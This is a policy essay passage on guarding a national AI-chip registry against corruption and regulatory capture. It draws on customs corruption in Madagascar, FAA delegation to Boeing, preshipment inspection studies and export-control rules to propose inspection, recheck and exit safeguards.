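Random assignment works only if nobody can interfere with it. Madagascar's customs service was supposed to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. But 10% of the declarations on which tax was due at the country's main port in 2015–17 were assigned in breach of the rules, according to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*. Accomplices in the IT department had steered certain brokers' declarations to certain inspectors, who cleared them faster and were less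 likely to call them fraudulent. Without the scheme, tax revenue at the port would have been about 3% higher.

Customs then had a third party assign inspectors, but *Corruption in Customs* reports that this led to a new form of manipulation that revived the corruption. A registry should assign its inspectors as openly as it draws its sample of servers, and someone outside the registry should compare the assignments with the inspections that actually took place.

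### Boeing and the American aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight control function called MCAS had activated on both flights.

The FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA had not stayed closely involved with the 737 MAX. Its office overseeing Boeing had delegated a high percentage of the approvals, seemed to have too few specialists,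 and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The certification documents did not keep up with changes to the design of MCAS during the program.

The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. One whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that they had been responsible both for preparing engines for a test and for conducting that test on the FAA's behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" on regulatory capture.

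After the crashes, the FAA took back a task it had delegated to Boeing, that of issuing the airworthiness certificates which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. Boeing lost the authority to issue them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA began to return the task, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA reported comparable production quality findings whether Boeing or the agency had issued the certificates, and it let Boeing issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026). Boeing has also changed how it manages the employees who act for the FAA. According to The Air Current, an expert panel found that this had reduced opportunities for interference, but Boeing employees doubted that the company's wider safety program would last.

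A registry could use the same method before it trusts an operator's counts. The operator's staff and state inspectors would take turns counting halls, and the registry would compare the results. If the state's teams found 12 mismatches per 1,000 servers and the operator's teams found two, the operator would not be ready to count alone. The registry should assign the turns at random, because Boeing knew in advance which weeks were its own. It should also publish its figures, since the FAA's announcement did not include any. The FAA's comparison covered only the final step of production, so it does not show that Boeing can safely approve a new design, which is the stage where the MCAS problems arose.

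Counting chips is much simpler than certifying flight controls, so a small agency has a better chance of understanding the work it delegates. But the FAA could take back the job of issuing certificates because it had inspectors who knew how to do it. A state that has never counted chips could not take over the counting in the same way, which is a good reason for its own staff to do some of it every year.

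### Private inspectors at the border

Many developing countries have hired private firms to provide information that their own officials could not or would not collect. Indonesia began in 1985, and by the end of 2000 about 50 countries had paid European inspection companies to examine imports before they left the country of origin. The companies reported the value and tariff class of each shipment, and the importing country's customs officers still collected the duty.

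In *Integrity for Hire*, Yang (2008) studied import duties from 1980 to 2000 in 104 countries, 19 of which he could observe before and after they hired inspectors. Duties rose by 15–30% in the first five years of inspection. Other tax revenue barely changed, which suggests that the increase did not come from a general improvement in the economy or the tax system. On a conservative estimate, inspection cost $0.90 for every $100 of imports and brought in another $2.29 in duty, about 2.6 times its cost. *Using Internal and External Sources of Information to Reduce Customs Evasion* (2025) also found that inspections significantly reduced the gaps in trade statistics that researchers use as a sign of fraud.

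Other results are less encouraging. Anson's *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* found that inspection reduced the underreporting of import values in the Philippines but increased it in Argentina and Indonesia. Yang's study of the Philippines from 1989 to 1992 could not rule out that inspection had no effect on total evasion. The program covered less than half of imports at the time, and importers shifted goods into uninspected categories. The two Philippine findings may be compatible, since importers can report values more honestly and still avoid duty in other ways.

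The Philippine experience points to a risk for a chip registry that inspects only the big campuses. Someone could divert chips through small sites, free zones or a company just under the reporting threshold, and the inspections would keep finding nothing wrong. The registry should therefore include some small sites in every year's random draw.

Hiring inspectors also doesn't help a government that ignores their reports. Yang notes that some countries may have hired them mainly to satisfy international lenders. In a World Bank note, *Increasing the Effectiveness of Preshipment Inspection Services*, Dutz warns governments not to treat private inspection as a substitute for customs reform. The financial case is also weaker for chips, because an accurate count brings in no customs duty to pay for the inspectors.

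### The case for trusting the operator more

A defender of delegation could reply that a weak agency is often worse than the company it oversees. An untrained inspector makes more mistakes than a hyperscaler's own technicians, and a corrupt one can do damage. American aviation also had an excellent safety record while relying heavily on delegation. The 2019 review noted that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years.

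Large operators also have a lot to lose. If Microsoft hid 24 chips from a host state, it would gain little and risk losing government contracts, export privileges and customers' trust. This deterrent is much weaker for a new company with a few big customers and no other business to protect. It also works only if someone is likely to discover the deception. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certification for false reports, but most had little reason to worry because nobody repeated their measurements.

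Research on management-based regulation makes a more careful case for delegation. *Are management-based regulations effective?* explains that under this approach, each company has to review its own processes and develop goals and procedures that reduce risk. The regulator doesn't prescribe a technology or a result. Coglianese and Lazer conclude in *Management-Based Regulation* that this can work well when companies differ widely and the regulator has trouble monitoring the results.

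Data centers meet only the first of these conditions. A hyperscaler, a neocloud and a university run their sites very differently, so it makes sense to let each write its own procedures for receiving servers, logging repairs and controlling access to the inventory. But the result that matters for a registry is the number of chips, which an inspector can check, so the state doesn't need to accept good procedures in place of a count.

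Management-based regulation is also hard for a weak state. Coglianese and Lazer point out that regulators have to intervene at several stages of a company's work, and that it is often unclear what "good management" means. An official who can't tell whether 20,000 chips are present probably can't judge a 200-page inventory control plan.

A reasonable compromise is to let large operators design their own procedures and do most of the counting, while the state recounts a randomly chosen part. The state could visit operators less often if their counts keep matching its own, but it should never stop visiting them entirely.

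### Who chooses and pays the inspector

The state should assign contractors to sites at random and pay them from a common fund that every operator pays into according to the number of chips it runs. Inspecting the example campus takes four people about two days. If a contractor charged a hypothetical $20,000, a levy of $1 per chip would cover it, while the hardware cost about $31,000 per chip in 2025. The fee should be fixed in advance and high enough to pay for a real inspection, because a contractor that loses money on every visit will be tempted to skip some racks.

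The American rule of January 2026 is a useful test of these principles because it requires an outside laboratory to review some chip exports. It covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 exported from the United States to China or Macau. The government now considers these exports case by case instead of presuming refusal, provided that, among other conditions, a laboratory reviews every shipment in the United States to confirm the chips' technical capabilities. The laboratory may test a sample, which it selects itself. It must not own a stake in any party to the deal or gain anything from the export except its fee.

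However, the exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, though the rule does not specify who pays. The laboratory also sends its certificate to the exporter, who submits it to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that laboratories with no ties to manufacturers or suppliers will give unbiased results. But in Gujarat, a fee and the hope of more work seem to have been enough to make auditors report falsely.

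The Bureau has some protection. It can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and it plans to check exporters' certifications routinely, using whatever methods it sees fit. The system may work well if the Bureau retests a random share of the chips, but the rule does not commit it to doing so. The Bureau could also easily assign laboratories at random, since it expects only about 100 more license applications a year. Even then, a host state would still need its own count, because the test shows what a chip can do when it leaves the United States but does not track where it goes afterwards.

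Rechecks keep contractors honest. If a contractor inspects 283 servers at the example campus, a second team could recheck a random 57 of them, or about 20%. If the contractor had reported five missing servers as present, the second team would have about a 68% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. It should finish before the freeze on moving hardware ends. The team could come from the registry or a university, as long as it never competes for the main contract.

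### Protecting the registry's own staff and data

Rotating auditors helps, but probably less than people expect. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, because the next auditor had the same incentives. In Madagascar, though, inspectors were more likely to take part in the scheme the longer they had worked at the port, which suggests personal ties matter. A random draw already provides some rotation, because with four contractors, the same one has a one-in-four chance of returning to a site the next year. The registry should also rotate its own officials, including whoever reviews the operator's explanations for missing chips.

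Limits on job moves are harder to design, and none of these cases shows how long a waiting period should be. A one-year ban on officials working for any operator they have inspected seems a sensible start, perhaps with two years for the head of the registry. A much longer ban could backfire in a country with few chip experts, since most of them would refuse to join the registry. The state could pay part of the official's salary during the waiting period. Officials should also have to disclose job talks with an operator and immediately hand over any cases that involve it. Someone who joins the registry from an operator brings useful knowledge, but should stay away from the former employer's sites for the same length of time.

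The state's own copy of the operator's data protects against changes by the operator, but a captured registry could still alter that copy. A second copy should therefore go to a body with no role in data center policy, such as the national audit office. If the registry later changed 19,800 chips to 20,000 under pressure from a minister, the auditors could see the change and ask who had approved it.

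A verifier from abroad is most valuable where the government owns part of the operator or badly wants its investment. Neighboring countries could lend each other inspectors for a week a year, which would also help with the shortage of experts. The inspectors should not come from the operator's home country. The 737 MAX review shows that such a team can criticize its host frankly, but the FAA invited it only after two crashes and limited what it could examine. A host state should agree in advance which records the inspectors may see, let them choose some of the sites, and allow them to publish their findings without its approval. A government that wants to hide something may refuse, but other countries can treat the refusal as a reason for suspicion.

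Each year, the registry should publish how many servers inspectors checked, how many did not match, and how many remain unexplained. A low error rate can mean that the operator is careful or that the inspector is careless. Suppose a contractor finds one mismatch among 283 servers, or 0.4%, and a second team finds three among the 57 it rechecks, or 5.3%. Comparing the two rates is a much better test of the contractor than the 0.4% alone. In Madagascar, the most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they had steered the most valuable declarations to themselves.

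| Source of pressure | Most useful safeguards | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows more | Rechecks, and regular counts by the state's own staff | Officials may still adopt the operator's definitions |
| The operator offers better jobs | Waiting periods, rotation | Informal promises are hard to prove |
| The state fears losing investment | Published error rates, common rules with neighboring countries | Ministers can still cut the registry's budget |
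| The state is a business partner | Foreign inspectors, a copy of the data at the audit office | The government can refuse to invite anyone |
| The home government has better data | Reports direct to the host state, inspectors from a third country | The home government can still threaten chip supplies |

All of these safeguards need political support. According to the World Bank, Madagascar's customs managers faced strikes, personal threats and intimidation from politically connected firms, and relied on backing from the finance ministry. The head of a registry should have a fixed term, so that a minister cannot easily dismiss them for fining a company with political connections.

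### If the operator refuses access or leaves

If an operator turns inspectors away, officials should mark every registry entry for the site "not verified" that same day, with the date of the last successful check, and inform any government that relies on the data. Customs should stop AI servers from crossing the border to or from the site. The registry can then impose daily fines and ask a court for an order to enter with the police. The government can also withhold permits and grid connections for the operator's next building, which may worry the company more than a fine.

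Shutting the site down is a last resort. In Gujarat, a plant that fails to submit its audit risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity. A data center is harder to cut off because hospitals, banks and ministries may depend on it, and the operator knows this. The regulator can more credibly threaten to bar the operator from taking new AI customers, and then to order it to switch off only the halls that inspectors could not enter, after giving customers time to move their work. The government should also have a backup for its own services, because the operator will not take a shutdown order seriously if the tax office, for example, can run only on the operator's cloud.

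The state can also ask the chip supplier or the exporting country to stop further deliveries. This could be very effective against a company that needs new chips every year. But it gives a foreign government a say in a domestic dispute, and that government may side with its own company, so the state should probably try its own powers first.

An operator may instead threaten to leave. The threat is strongest before construction, when the company can still choose another country. Once it has paid for the buildings and the grid connection, leaving costs it much more, though it can still take the chips. The state should therefore write inspection rights and exit terms into the original permit. These terms could include a bank guarantee, which Gujarat's regulator required from about 3% of the plants in the year before the experiment. At the 2025 price of H100s, a guarantee of 1% of the hardware's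 value would be about $6.25 million for the example campus.

The exit terms should require a closing count before any hardware moves. Suppose the operator of the example campus leaves with 20,000 chips on the books. Officials scan 12,000 of them onto trucks for export, and a local company buys another 7,900 and registers them:

20,000 − 12,000 − 7,900 = 100 chips unaccounted for

The state would hold the guarantee until the operator explained the missing 100. The duty to keep records for five years should also continue after the company has gone, and a named representative in the country should be able to answer questions.

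If the company leaves without notice, officials still have its last quarterly list and the movement notices since then. They should send the serial numbers to customs at once and ask the landlord to let them into the halls. The electricity company can tell them whether the site is still drawing power. Officials shouldn't reduce the site's total in the registry to zero just because the operator has closed its local office, since the chips may still be running for someone else.
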